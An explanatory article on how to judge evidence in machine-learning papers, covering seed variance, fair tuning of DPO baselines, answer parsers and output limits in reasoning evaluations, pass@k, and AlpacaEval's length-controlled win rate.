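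Chance variation can mislead even when nobody reports results selectively. *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026), a paper on image recognition, compares five configurations of a detector whose scores span 1.54 points. The researchers retrained one configuration with four more seeds and found that this span was about 2.2 standard deviations, while five runs of a single configuration would be expected to span 2.3. Their first run, seed 0, happened to be the best of the five, 1.08 points above the average.

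The same experiment shows that a standard deviation calculated from very few seeds can be much too low. On one metric, the standard deviation was 0.0030 across the first three seeds, but adding two more seeds raised it to 0.0245, about eight times as much.

Runs don't always follow a bell curve. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of DPO that collects new preference labels during training, and compared picking answer pairs at random with picking the most informative ones. It also measured general ability as average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. In one setting, using the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, general ability fell by an average of 9.55 points with random picking, with a standard deviation of 15.90. Oh and colleagues trace this to collapse on some seeds. Two runs that lost almost nothing and a third that lost 28 points would give nearly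 those figures, though no run would be close to the average. With picking the most informative pairs, general ability rose by 0.06 points, with a standard deviation of 0.36. Reporting only the best run of each method would have hidden the one clear advantage of picking informative pairs, which was that it avoided these collapses. When authors have only a handful of runs, listing every score is better than giving a mean and standard deviation.

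### Nine reasoning models over 20 seeds

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) carried out the fullest check of this kind on post-trained models in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They tested each of nine open reasoning models (six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion) with 20 evaluation seeds on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (another competition, with 40 questions) and the 500 problems of MATH500. The seed changed only which answers a model sampled.

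Hochlehnert and colleagues give the standard deviation across seeds as 5 to 15 points, with the largest values on the two small benchmarks. The 15 looks more like a range than a standard deviation. If the answers to 30 questions vary independently, the standard deviation can't exceed 9.1 points, and it reaches that limit only when the model has even odds on every question. No AIME 2024 entry in their later results goes above 8.9. Still, even 5 points is more than the gains that many papers report. The papers they surveyed also differed greatly in how much they repeated their tests. DeepSeek averaged 64 answers per question, the DeepScaleR team 16, and STILL-3's developers 5.

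Sampling settings also changed the scores. Temperature controls how readily a model picks less likely tokens, and varying it between 0 and 1 changed a model's accuracy by up to 15 points. Varying top_p, a cutoff that excludes the least likely tokens, changed it by up to 8 points. Higher temperatures tended to give better but less stable scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning each model's temperature for accuracy, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against adjusting it just to reduce variance.

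Hardware also affected scores, and one 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. For the conference version of the paper, Hochlehnert and colleagues tried to eliminate this effect. When they ran identical software on the same type of GPU on two platforms, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 7.3% on one and 11.3% on the other. When they forced the GPU operations to be deterministic, OpenThinker2-7B still scored 53.0% on one type of GPU and 57.1% on another. When they repeated a test on the same cluster with the same seeds, a third model's score ranged from 19.3% to 23.0%. Ordinary resampling could produce a range that wide, but using the same seeds was supposed to prevent any variation by fixing the answers. They conclude that differences of 2 to 5 points persist even under strict controls.

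Hochlehnert and colleagues also compared two evaluation frameworks, the programs that put questions to a model and mark its answers. They call the framework's effect on scores generally small, and one model did score 26.6 with both. But the second model scored 22.2 with one framework and 17.7 with the other, a large difference of 4.5 points.

#### What failed and what held

They then re-evaluated several families of published models under one protocol, using the same GPU type and framework, settings tuned for each model, ten seeds on AIME and AMC, and three on the larger benchmarks. These are some of the scores from the first version of the paper, with standard deviations over evaluation seeds.

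| Model | Training added | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | none (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS2 | reinforcement learning | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
| DeepScaleR | reinforcement learning | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | none (starting model) | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
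| Oat-Zero 7B | reinforcement learning | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | none (comparison model) | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 | 77.1 ± 1.2 |
| OpenThinker 7B | supervised finetuning | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 26.0 ± 4.4 | 88.3 ± 1.4 |

The clearest failure was OpenRS, a set of three models trained by reinforcement learning from R1-Distill. Its developers reported gains of 10 to 15% on AIME, AMC and a third benchmark, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement for any of the three models. Most other models trained this way from R1-Distill gained little or gained only on AIME 2024, which suggests overfitting to a familiar test.

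DeepScaleR's gain over the same starting model is larger than chance variation would likely produce. The table's ranges for the two models, 37.0 ± 6.6 and 28.7 ± 4.8, overlap because the ± values are standard deviations of single evaluations, while each score is an average of ten. The standard errors are 2.1 and 1.5, so the difference of 8.3 points has a standard error of 2.6 and is more than three times as large. Open-RS2's gain of 2.6 points is only about 0.9 standard errors. Readers could make the same mistake with the paper's opening figure, which compares the gains of recent methods with the whole range of R1-Distill's scores. That test is fair for a score from a single evaluation but too strict for an average over many, and DeepScaleR would have trouble passing it.

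Reinforcement learning also produced real gains when it started from base models, which have had no instruction tuning. Oat-Zero, which Liu and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO, gained 15 points on MATH500. But its gain on AIME 2024 did not carry over to AIME 2025, and Qwen's instruction-tuned version of the same base model scored higher on MATH500, at 82.9. Open Reasoner Zero was the only 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning that clearly beat its instruction-tuned counterpart, which it did on five of the six benchmarks.

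Supervised finetuning on the written reasoning of stronger models did best. OpenThinker scores 18 points higher than Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on AIME 2024 and 19 points higher on AIME 2025, and these gains are too large for chance to explain.

#### What more seeds cannot fix

The first version of the paper recommended at least ten evaluation seeds for small benchmarks, and the conference version raised this to 30. More seeds reduce only the variation in sampled answers. R1-Distill's figures on AIME 2024 allow a rough estimate of how much variation comes from sampling and how much from the choice of questions. For one pass through the questions, the formula for a proportion gives a total standard error of 8.3 points, and the spread across seeds gives a standard error of 4.8 points from sampling alone. Because variances add, the choice of questions contributes $\sqrt{8.3^2 - 4.8^2}$, or about 6.7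 points, which would remain however many times the model was tested.

Treating repeated answers as new questions makes the standard error too small. Ten passes through 30 questions produce 300 answers, and the formula with $n = 300$ gives a standard error of 2.6 points. The correct calculation groups answers to the same question and gives about 6.9 points. *evalci* cites a finding that grouped, or clustered, standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones. Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors 40 to 60% too small, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

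Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested one finished model per published result. They varied the seed for evaluation but not for training, so their results show that the released DeepScaleR model is better than R1-Distill, but not that repeating DeepScaleR's training would produce a model as good. If a team trained ten models and released the one that happened to turn out best, that model would easily pass the re-evaluation because it really is better than the other nine.

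### What a few runs can show

Authors often answer a request for more seeds by pointing to the cost, and sometimes they are right. A useful approximation is that detecting a true difference $\delta$ four times out of five takes about $16\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$ training runs of each method. With a spread of 2.27 points, that means around 20 runs each for a two-point gain. For a six-point gain about four would do. (The formula gives slightly too few when the answer is this small.)

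Four runs of a DPO variant on a small model take little compute. Gupta and colleagues trained AlphaPO on Mistral and Llama 3 in about 2.3 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 18 GPU-hours a run, so four seeds each for AlphaPO and SimPO would take about 150 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning and larger models can take far more, but there are options in between that need less compute.

One way to estimate chance variation is to train a smaller model with several seeds. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) compares four designs for pretraining language models. Repeating every run would have been impractical, so the researchers retrained all four designs with three seeds at a small scale only. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.30 standard errors either side of the mean instead of the usual 1.96, but the new design's advantage was still clear. The method's weakness is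 that it assumes a large model's results vary across seeds about as much as a small one's.

Another option is to run multiple seeds for the comparison that matters most to the argument. *Gaze World Model* (2026), a computer vision paper, does this for one component, training the full method and the ablated version three times each, for six runs in all. Its other ablations compare single models. Removing the component lowered one score by 1.9 points (p = 0.04) and another by 1.1 points (p = 0.17), so the researchers could claim an effect only on the first. This approach works best if researchers choose the comparison before they see which one looks good.

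Training runs can be paired as well, by giving both methods the same seed and so, usually, the same order of examples. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) does this to compare VEPO, a reinforcement learning method, with GRPO. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, VEPO scored 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points higher than GRPO on the three shared seeds. The average gain is 2.2 points, with a 95% interval of about ±1.2 if the runs are treated as separate and ±0.4 if they are treated as pairs. The paired interval is narrower because a seed that was good for one method was good for the other. The paper also reports an ablation on the same three seeds, which lowered the score by 1.2, 1.5 and 1.4 points. It reports the variation between seeds separately from the uncertainty over test problems.

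If a paper reports only that the new method won on all three seeds, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because with two equally good methods, one or the other will win all three one time in four. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) has an extreme case, a difference 148 times its standard deviation, for which a test that counts only wins and losses still gives p = 0.25. Such a test needs at least six seeds to reach p < 0.05. The sizes of the differences provide far more information, which is another reason to report them.

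When retraining isn't possible, authors can still repeat the evaluation, which takes little compute and at least removes the noise from sampled answers. Another option is to train only the baseline several times and use its spread as a rough guide. If that spread were 2.27 points, two single runs of the same method would differ by six points or more about 6% of the time. This puts the fictional paper's headline gain in some doubt, even though its error bar over prompts looked small enough to support the gain.

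Running too few seeds can also hide a real difference, which may be why a paper reports "no significant difference" after removing a component. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), whose experiments don't involve language models, a test with five seeds failed to distinguish the new method from its baselines in a noisy environment. The researchers estimated that five seeds would detect even a 1.5-fold difference only 33% of the time, compared with 69% for ten seeds and 84% for fifteen. They then ran fifteen, and the new method beat every baseline with p < 0.002.

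## Checking whether the baseline was given a fair chance

Training DPO with ten seeds reduces the noise in its measured performance but doesn't correct for a bad learning rate. The fictional paper's six-point gain could therefore pass every test for chance variation and still disappear if its authors put as much effort into DPO as into their own method. Five checks cover most of the ways a baseline ends up too low.

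| Check | How a failure looks in the paper | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tuning budgets | A search range for the new method and a single setting for DPO | The number of settings tried for each method, with every score |
| Equal data and compute | An extra answer, training round or better set of labels for the new method only | A baseline with the same data and as much training |
| Prompt and answer parser | A starting model that scores far below its developers' own figure | Both models' full answers to each question |
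| Output limit | Different limits for the two models, or no stated limit | The share of each model's answers that hit the limit |
| Trivial baseline | No rivals except other elaborate methods | A row for random choice, or for the starting model with a better prompt |

### Equal tuning budgets

A tuning budget is the number of settings that researchers try for a method before they report its best result. For DPO, the two settings that matter most are the learning rate and $\beta$. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) measured how much these matter. They instruction-tuned five sizes of the Qwen3 model, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the same data and then ran DPO on about 259,000 preference pairs. They tried the same nine combinations of three learning rates and three values of $\beta$ on every size, and added more where the results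 looked promising, for a total of 10 to 18 combinations per size. They scored the models on seven fixed benchmarks, such as school mathematics, and four chat benchmarks with a language model as judge. Including further runs on Llama models and on a second dataset, the study took nearly 12,000 GPU-hours.

On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best combination finished about 295 Elo points above the worst. Elo is the rating system used in chess, in which a lead of $d$ points corresponds to a winning probability of

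$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 295 points corresponds to a win rate of 84.5%. DPO's improvement over the instruction-tuned starting model was 176 points, or 73.3%, and the worst combinations left the model below its starting point. So a new method only as good as well-tuned DPO could beat badly tuned DPO on about five prompts in six.

Each combination had only one training seed, which inflates the gap a little, because the best and worst of 16 runs would lie about 3.5 standard deviations apart on average even if the settings made no difference. But chance alone would produce a 295-point gap only if identical runs had a standard deviation of about 84 Elo points, or 12 points of win rate in an even match. That is about five times what Li measured for DPO in another setting, so most of the gap is probably real.

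Few teams would publish DPO at its worst setting, but it is much easier to copy a setting that worked for somebody else. Mahadik and colleagues' results suggest that such a setting may not work well on a model of a different size. The nine shared combinations ranked similarly on the chat benchmarks across the two smallest models, and also across the three largest, but every correlation between a small model and a large one was negative. Averaged over all eleven benchmarks, the combination that did best at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst of the nine at 4 billion.

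Changing the preference data had a similar effect. Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine combinations on UltraFeedback, the source of prompts for most papers on DPO variants, and measured regret, which is 0 for the best combination and 1 for the worst. Carrying over the best setting from the first dataset gave a regret of 0 on the smallest model, 0.25 and 0.67 on the next two, and 1 on both the 8-billion and 14-billion models. They compared only two datasets, so nobody knows how often such reversals happen. But a sentence like "we use the DPO settings recommended in earlier work" is weak evidence that the comparison was fair.

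The score used to choose settings also matters. Some teams use the loss on held-out preference pairs, but the setting with the lowest loss had an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks, which is no better than picking at random if the scores are evenly spread. If authors tune DPO by its loss and their own method by its benchmark score, the two searches are unequal even when both cover 16 settings.

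Testing the same number of values for each setting can also give one method more runs than another. DPO has two main settings, SimPO has three, and AlphaPO, as Gupta and colleagues describe it, adds a fourth. With four values per setting, DPO gets 16 runs and AlphaPO gets 256. If every setting were equally good and runs had a standard deviation of 2.27 points, the best of 256 would still beat the best of 16 by about 2.4 points on average. Nobody searches all 256, but the advantage appears with far fewer runs. A reviewer should therefore ask for the number of runs as well as the values tried.

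Tuning a DPO baseline usually doesn't take too much compute, though authors may reply that it does. All nine UltraFeedback runs on the 8-billion-parameter model took 169 GPU-hours of training, or about 19 each. Tuning can also take less than that, because the rankings appear early. On the first dataset, the ranking after 30% of training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final one, depending on the model's size. A team could train all nine to that point and finish only the best three in around 90 GPU-hours, plus evaluation.

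Papers vary widely in how much they report about tuning their baselines. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe one procedure for all their methods. They fixed the learning rate and searched for the best $\beta$ (and margin, for SimPO), then fixed those and searched for the best learning rate. Searching in stages can miss the best combination, and Mahadik and colleagues recommend searching the settings together, but readers can at least see that DPO and SimPO were tuned the same way. Wu and colleagues write that they thoroughly tuned every baseline. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) reports a grid search for its new method, DPOP, but does not mention one for DPO.

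### AdaDPO's full grid

The best evidence of equal tuning is the full grid of results for both methods, which few papers print. *AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to doing so. Its method corrects an imbalance in DPO's loss, which pushes the rejected answer's probability down harder than it pushes the preferred answer's up. If the preferred answer has probability 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, and the reference model rates them equally, the push on the preferred answer is only a fifth as strong. AdaDPO compensates by giving the preferred answer a larger coefficient as the model comes to favour it.

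Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both methods at the same 16 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$, and tested all 32 models on AlpacaEval 2. The best AdaDPO model beats the best baseline model by 48.3 to 46.4 on length-controlled win rate and by 46.1 to 44.5 on raw win rate. From these scores alone, a reader would conclude that AdaDPO is slightly better.

Across the grid's 16 settings, AdaDPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in 13 but the higher raw win rate in only 9. If two methods were equally good and the settings were independent, one or the other would win at least 13 settings about 2% of the time and at least 9 about 80% of the time. The settings aren't independent, because they share test prompts and training data, so the 2% figure overstates the evidence. Still, the results are decent evidence that AdaDPO helps once answer length is controlled for,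 though they don't support the claim that it improves raw win rate. On Arena-Hard, DPO's best model scored slightly higher than AdaDPO's, 42.9 to 41.5, with overlapping error bars.

Even here the budgets are not quite equal. AdaDPO needs a cap, $C$, on its coefficient, and DPO doesn't. Chen and colleagues set $C$ to 2 in the main runs and tried seven values in an ablation, each at two learning rates. Length-controlled win rate peaked at 44.2 with $C=2$ and fell to 40.5 with $C=2.5$. They describe performance as robust between 1.5 and 2.5, but the 3.7-point drop is nearly twice AdaDPO's lead over DPO when both are at their best. It would help to know whether they chose 2 before or after seeing these scores.

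### Equal data and compute

A new method often needs something that the baseline doesn't get. DPOP uses a third answer for each prompt, the one the starting model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. When the model in training still ranks the rejected answer above the preferred one, DPOP also lowers the probability of this third answer. DPO uses only two answers, so part of DPOP's gain might come from the extra one. One test would be to add the third answer to DPO's data as a second rejected answer, but Sun doesn't report such a run. Sun did try two other ways of penalizing the third answer, and one scored slightly below plain DPO, which is indirect evidence that the extra answer alone is not enough to improve on DPO.

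Pan and colleagues' method needs extra compute because it uses two rounds of training instead of one. It trains a model with DPO or SimPO, then starts again from the original model and trains it with DPO, using the first result as the reference model. They report an average gain of 2.5 points in length-controlled win rate. Reviewers of a paper like this can check whether it also reports results for DPO with two passes over the data, or with twice the tuning.

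Preference labels can differ even when two methods use the same prompts. Many papers on DPO variants take prompts from UltraFeedback, have the model write several answers to each, and use a reward model to pick the best and worst. When Gupta and colleagues ran DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it scored 39.18 on AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) with answers ranked by PairRM, an older reward model, and 47.19 with answers ranked by ArmoRM. If a paper compared a new method trained on ArmoRM's rankings with DPO trained on PairRM's, it would show an eight-point gain even if the new method were no better than DPO.

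### One baseline across several papers

Because so many papers train the same model on nearly the same data, a reviewer can look up what other teams got for DPO. Three papers report length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in what appears to be the same setup:

| New method | DPO | SimPO | New method's score | Lead over DPO | Lead over SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaPO | 39.18 | 42.05 | 45.37 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
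| AlphaDPO | 40.2 | 43.8 | 46.6 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| DPOP | 41.84 | 44.01 | 46.35 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

The model and metric match across the three papers, and the data probably does too. Gupta and colleagues say they used PairRM for the AlphaPO row. Sun names a public file without the "armorm" label that appears on another model's file. Wu and colleagues name only an ArmoRM file for Llama, but they present ArmoRM as the change that defines a separate "v0.2" setup, so the scores above most likely come from PairRM. One small difference is that Gupta and colleagues generated their own answers by the usual recipe, while the other two papers used published files.

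The three DPO scores span 2.7 points. All three methods lead DPO by more than that, but their leads over SimPO, the stronger baseline, are about the same size as the spread. This comparison is not a significance test, because a quirk of one team's evaluation would affect every row of its table and cancel out when one score is subtracted from another. But the size of a lead over DPO does depend on whose DPO run a paper uses. Against the highest of the three DPO scores, AlphaPO's lead would shrink from 6.2 points to 3.5.

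Some of the spread may have nothing to do with training. Wu and colleagues give the Llama model a length-controlled score of 24.0 before training it, and Chen and colleagues give it 28.5. The 4.5-point difference must come from how they ran the test, perhaps from the sampling settings or a change in the judge. This is why comparing the starting model's scores is a good first step. Chen and colleagues' DPO score of 46.4 would look remarkable in the table above, but it can't be included because they don't say which reward model ranked their data.

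The papers' scores differ more with ArmoRM's rankings. Wu and colleagues report 51.9 for DPO and 55.6 for SimPO, while Gupta and colleagues report 47.19 and 51.66. AlphaPO's lead over SimPO in this setup is 1.4 points and AlphaDPO's is 3.1, both smaller than the gap between the two teams' SimPO scores. Wu and colleagues' DPO score is also slightly higher than Gupta and colleagues' SimPO score.

A method's score can also drop when other researchers use it as a baseline. AlphaDPO scored 46.6 in its own paper, 6.4 points above DPO, but 41.48 in Sun's paper, slightly below DPO. Wu and colleagues, who introduced AlphaDPO, warn that it adds a setting that needs manual tuning, and Sun may have run it with unsuitable settings. In Sun's table, DPOP beats AlphaDPO by five points, but it would trail by a quarter of a point if the table used Wu and colleagues' figure.

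Sun also lists the scores of the five best DPOP settings for Llama, which are useful for judging how much the search contributed. They are 46.35, 45.14, 44.47, 44.28 and 43.52. Sun concludes that the gains don't depend on a single brittle setting, but the second-best setting is only 1.1 points ahead of SimPO and the fifth scores below it.

Comparing papers can also reveal plain mistakes. On Gemma 2, Sun gives DPO a raw win rate of 70.40 and a length-controlled one of 66.90. Wu and colleagues report the same two numbers reversed, with 70.4 as the length-controlled score. DPO is also the only method in Sun's Gemma results whose length-controlled score is lower than its raw one. Sun most likely copied this row from earlier published results and swapped two cells. If so, DPOP leads DPO on Gemma by 7.8 points, not 11.3. The paper's headline gain on Gemma wouldn't change, because it is over AlphaDPO.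 Copied rows are still worth spotting, because a baseline from another team's evaluation isn't a controlled comparison even when it is copied correctly.

### The prompt and the answer parser

In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the usual baseline is the starting model itself. This baseline needs no training or tuning, but its score can still be too low because of how the answers are marked. A program (the parser) has to find each answer before marking it, and if the model writes the correct number in a form the parser doesn't recognise, the answer counts as wrong. Reinforcement learning with the same parser soon teaches the model to use the expected form, which raises its score without improving its mathematics.

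Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in a 2025 blog post that baselines were often reported too low. They examined seven reinforcement learning papers that had drawn a lot of attention online, some of which reported gains from random rewards, a single training example or the model's own confidence. They compared each paper's score for the starting model with the score from the model's developers or from Hochlehnert and colleagues' standardized tests. In most of the seven, the paper's score was much lower. In several, even the trained model scored below the outside score for the starting model. They attributed the low baselines to poor prompts and answer formats, weak parsers, unsuitable temperatures and different output limits, but could only guess at the causes for some papers because not all gave their evaluation settings.

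Their first example is *Spurious Rewards*, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. It reported a starting score of about 49% on the MATH-500 benchmark, where Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same model. The second column below gives the reported gains, and the third gives what is left of them if the starting score was really 64.3%.

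| Reward during training | Reported gain (points) | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | about 14 |
| Majority vote of the model's own answers | 26.5 | about 11 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | about 9 |
| Correct answer to a single example | 24.4 | about 9 |
| Random | 21.4 | about 6 |
| Answer format only | 16.4 | about 1 |

The last row fits the parser explanation well. Rewarding the model only for the form of its answers raised its score by 16 points, about the size of the gap between the two baselines.

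However, as one commenter on the post objected, the third column combines a starting score from one evaluation with final scores from another. A better test might have raised only the starting model's score by 15 points, or it might have raised every score by 15 points and left the gains intact. Someone would have to run the starting and trained models through the same evaluation to find out which. The commenter also found 49% quite believable, because Qwen's developers had reported only 55.4% for the base model.

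The post's authors replied that 55.4% was for the full MATH benchmark, not MATH-500, and that two other papers had measured 63.6% and 64.8% on MATH-500. Those results support a figure of about 64%, but the difference in benchmarks doesn't fully explain the gap. If the 500 problems are a random sample of the full set, a model that scores 55.4% on the full set should score within about 4 or 5 points of that on the sample, not 9 points above it. Qwen's developers and the later teams probably also prompted or marked the model differently, which makes it harder to say what the right baseline is.

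In response to the main objection, the authors agreed that re-evaluating every model under one setup would be ideal, but said they couldn't because, as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained models. They argued more narrowly that if a change of prompt or temperature can produce the same gain, it is doubtful that the training improved reasoning. The commenter eventually read the post as showing that the seven papers gave too little evidence for their conclusions, which is a weaker and fairer criticism than saying the conclusions are false.

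In one comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues put both models through the same evaluation. Oat-Zero, which was trained from this same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers, gained 15 points, close to the 14 points in the first row of the table. So the corrected figures may be about right, at least for training with genuine rewards.

Chandak and colleagues asked authors to release their models and the full text of the answers behind each score. A reviewer can then check the parser without a GPU by reading twenty of the starting model's answers that were marked wrong and counting how many are right.

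### The output limit

Evaluators cap the number of tokens a model may write, and they mark an answer wrong if it reaches the cap before giving a conclusion. Suppose a starting model gets 60% of its finished answers right but reaches the cap on a fifth of the questions, so it scores 48%. Training that only taught it to finish sooner could raise the score to 60%, provided the unfinished questions were no harder than the rest.

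This kind of gain has some value, because shorter answers take less compute and people like answers that finish. But it isn't better reasoning, and it shrinks if both models have a higher token limit. Authors can test for it by doubling the limit for both models and reporting how many answers still hit it. The problem is worse when a paper gives its trained model a limit of 16,000 tokens but takes the starting model's score from a test with a limit of 4,000, because the two scores don't measure the same thing.

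### The number of attempts

Another way to favour the trained model is to give it more tries. The measure pass@k counts a question as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If a model solves a question with probability $p$ on each try, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes papers that report pass@k for the trained model but give the starting model far fewer attempts. The extra attempts alone can produce a large gap. If a model has probability $p = 0.3$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@8 is 94%. The paper recommends plotting both models' scores against $k$ so that readers can compare them at any number of attempts.

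They also re-evaluated seven published models with one set of prompts, one answer checker and matched limits, averaging 32 attempts per question. Some of the results were:

| Model | Benchmark | Reported | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 43.1 | 38.5 |
| Polaris 7B | AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 66.5 |
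| Polaris 7B | AMC 2023 | 89.0 | 93.6 |
| Nemotron 1.5B | AMC 2023 | 79.3 | 85.7 |
| Nemotron 1.5B | Minerva | 48.0 | 39.3 |

Of 14 scores, eight fell and six rose, so the original teams did not inflate their results across the board. The largest drop was from 46.7%, which is 14 right answers out of 30 and could have come from a single lucky pass through AIME.

Averaging over many attempts, unlike reporting pass@64, doesn't raise the expected score above that of a single attempt; it only reduces noise. Tu and colleagues are therefore wrong to explain the drops partly by saying that averaging over 64 attempts inflated STILL-3's score. Polaris's AIME score also fell by six points, although Tu and colleagues averaged over 32 attempts, just as its developers had. Differences in the prompt, sampling settings or benchmark version, which Tu and colleagues also mention, are likelier causes.

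The comparison covers only the trained models' scores. It shows that many published figures depend on the test setup, but a lower score for the trained model means a smaller gain only if the starting model's score doesn't also fall. Checking this requires running both models through the same test, as in the objection to Chandak and colleagues' post.

### Trivial baselines

Even when every method in the table has had a fair chance, the table may be missing the simplest alternative. For reinforcement learning on mathematics, this is the starting model with a few worked examples in its prompt. Chandak and colleagues point out that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat that baseline, since it requires no training. A random reward is another useful trivial baseline, because a new reward that raises a score by 20 points is less impressive if a random one raises it by nearly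 as much.

For methods that choose their training data, the trivial baseline is random selection. Oh and colleagues used it in their study of online DPO, where a judge labels answers that the model generates during training. They compared it with active selection, which first picks the prompts on which the model is least certain, then the pairs of answers that the model itself rates furthest apart. Both methods got the same number of labels and the same amount of training.

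Active selection hardly improved on random selection. For Qwen3-1.7B, with a strong reward model as judge, both methods won about 50 to 60% of comparisons with the starting model, and the difference between them was not significant. With GPT-5-mini as judge, actively selected pairs did worse than random ones. Oh and colleagues suggest that answers from the current model are already so relevant to its training that almost any pair is a good one. They report that active selection has about 20 times the time overhead of random selection in each cycle of labelling and training. Comparing the methods with equal numbers of labels therefore favoured active selection, because random selection could have used many more labels in the same computing time.

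The main exception was Gemma-2B, where active selection prevented the collapses that occurred with some seeds under random selection. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, active selection also preserved more of every model's general ability, but random selection won more comparisons. The experiments cover one selection method and models of up to 7 billion parameters, so a different method might do better. They also used automatic judges. If people did the labelling, a method that needed half as many labels could justify a great deal of computing time, but the experiments gave no sign that this one needs fewer.

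Random choice is also hard to beat in hyperparameter search. Mahadik and colleagues compared four adaptive search methods with random search, using simulations built from their DPO results. With a budget of about two full training runs, none of the four was detectably better. With eight times as much time, one method beat random search in all four versions of the simulation, and the other three beat it in some. Authors who want to give DPO a fair chance can therefore start by trying a few random settings.

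## Checking which benchmarks and judges were reported

Fair tuning and several seeds make each score more trustworthy, but the authors still choose which scores to print. Suppose the team behind the fictional paper compared its method with DPO on five benchmarks and put only the six-point gain in the abstract. If the two methods are equally good and the benchmarks are independent, the new method has a 97% chance of leading on at least one benchmark and a 12% chance of at least one lead that looks statistically significant. Real benchmarks overlap, which lowers both figures.

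Benchmarks also reward different things, and adding prompts doesn't change that. If a method makes answers longer and the judge scores long answers higher, the gain on that benchmark is real and will replicate. The authors mislead readers when they pick the benchmark because of the gain and then claim that the method is better in general.

### How AlpacaEval scores an answer

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the benchmark calculates its raw win rate. For each of 805 prompts, the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer that GPT-4 Turbo also generated. The judge receives the two answers in random order and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

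This judge likes detail. When the researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%. They therefore fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference for model $m$ on instruction $x$:

$$P_m(x) = \sigma\bigl(a_m + b_m\tanh(\Delta_x/s) + c_m\,g_x\bigr)$$

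- $a_m$ is the model's general strength against the baseline.
- $\Delta_x$ is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences. The tanh function flattens out, so very large differences count for little extra.
- $b_m$ is how strongly the judge's preferences follow length for this model.
- $g_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and $c_m$ is how much that difficulty matters for this model.

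To calculate the length-controlled win rate, the researchers estimate $g_x$ once from all the models on the leaderboard, then fit the other coefficients to the tested model's 805 results. Finally, they set $\Delta_x$ to zero, which removes the length term, and average the predicted preferences. This average is an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

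For an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, with $b_m = 0.8$, the length term is $0.8 \times 0.76$, or about 0.6. If the strength and difficulty terms add up to $-0.6$, the regression predicts a 50% preference with the length term and 35% without it.

On the leaderboard of March 2024, a Mistral model trained with DPO had a raw win rate of 34.9%, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had 15.8%. The Mistral model's answers averaged 2,616 characters and GPT-4's averaged 1,140. After the adjustment for length, the Mistral model scored 30.0% and GPT-4 scored 30.2%. The adjusted rankings also agree slightly better with those of Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for that improvement is modest (p = 0.07).

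The length adjustment can be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left only the strong ones whole. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 12.2%, even with a safeguard against this trick. They also don't try to correct for other things that judges like, such as lists.

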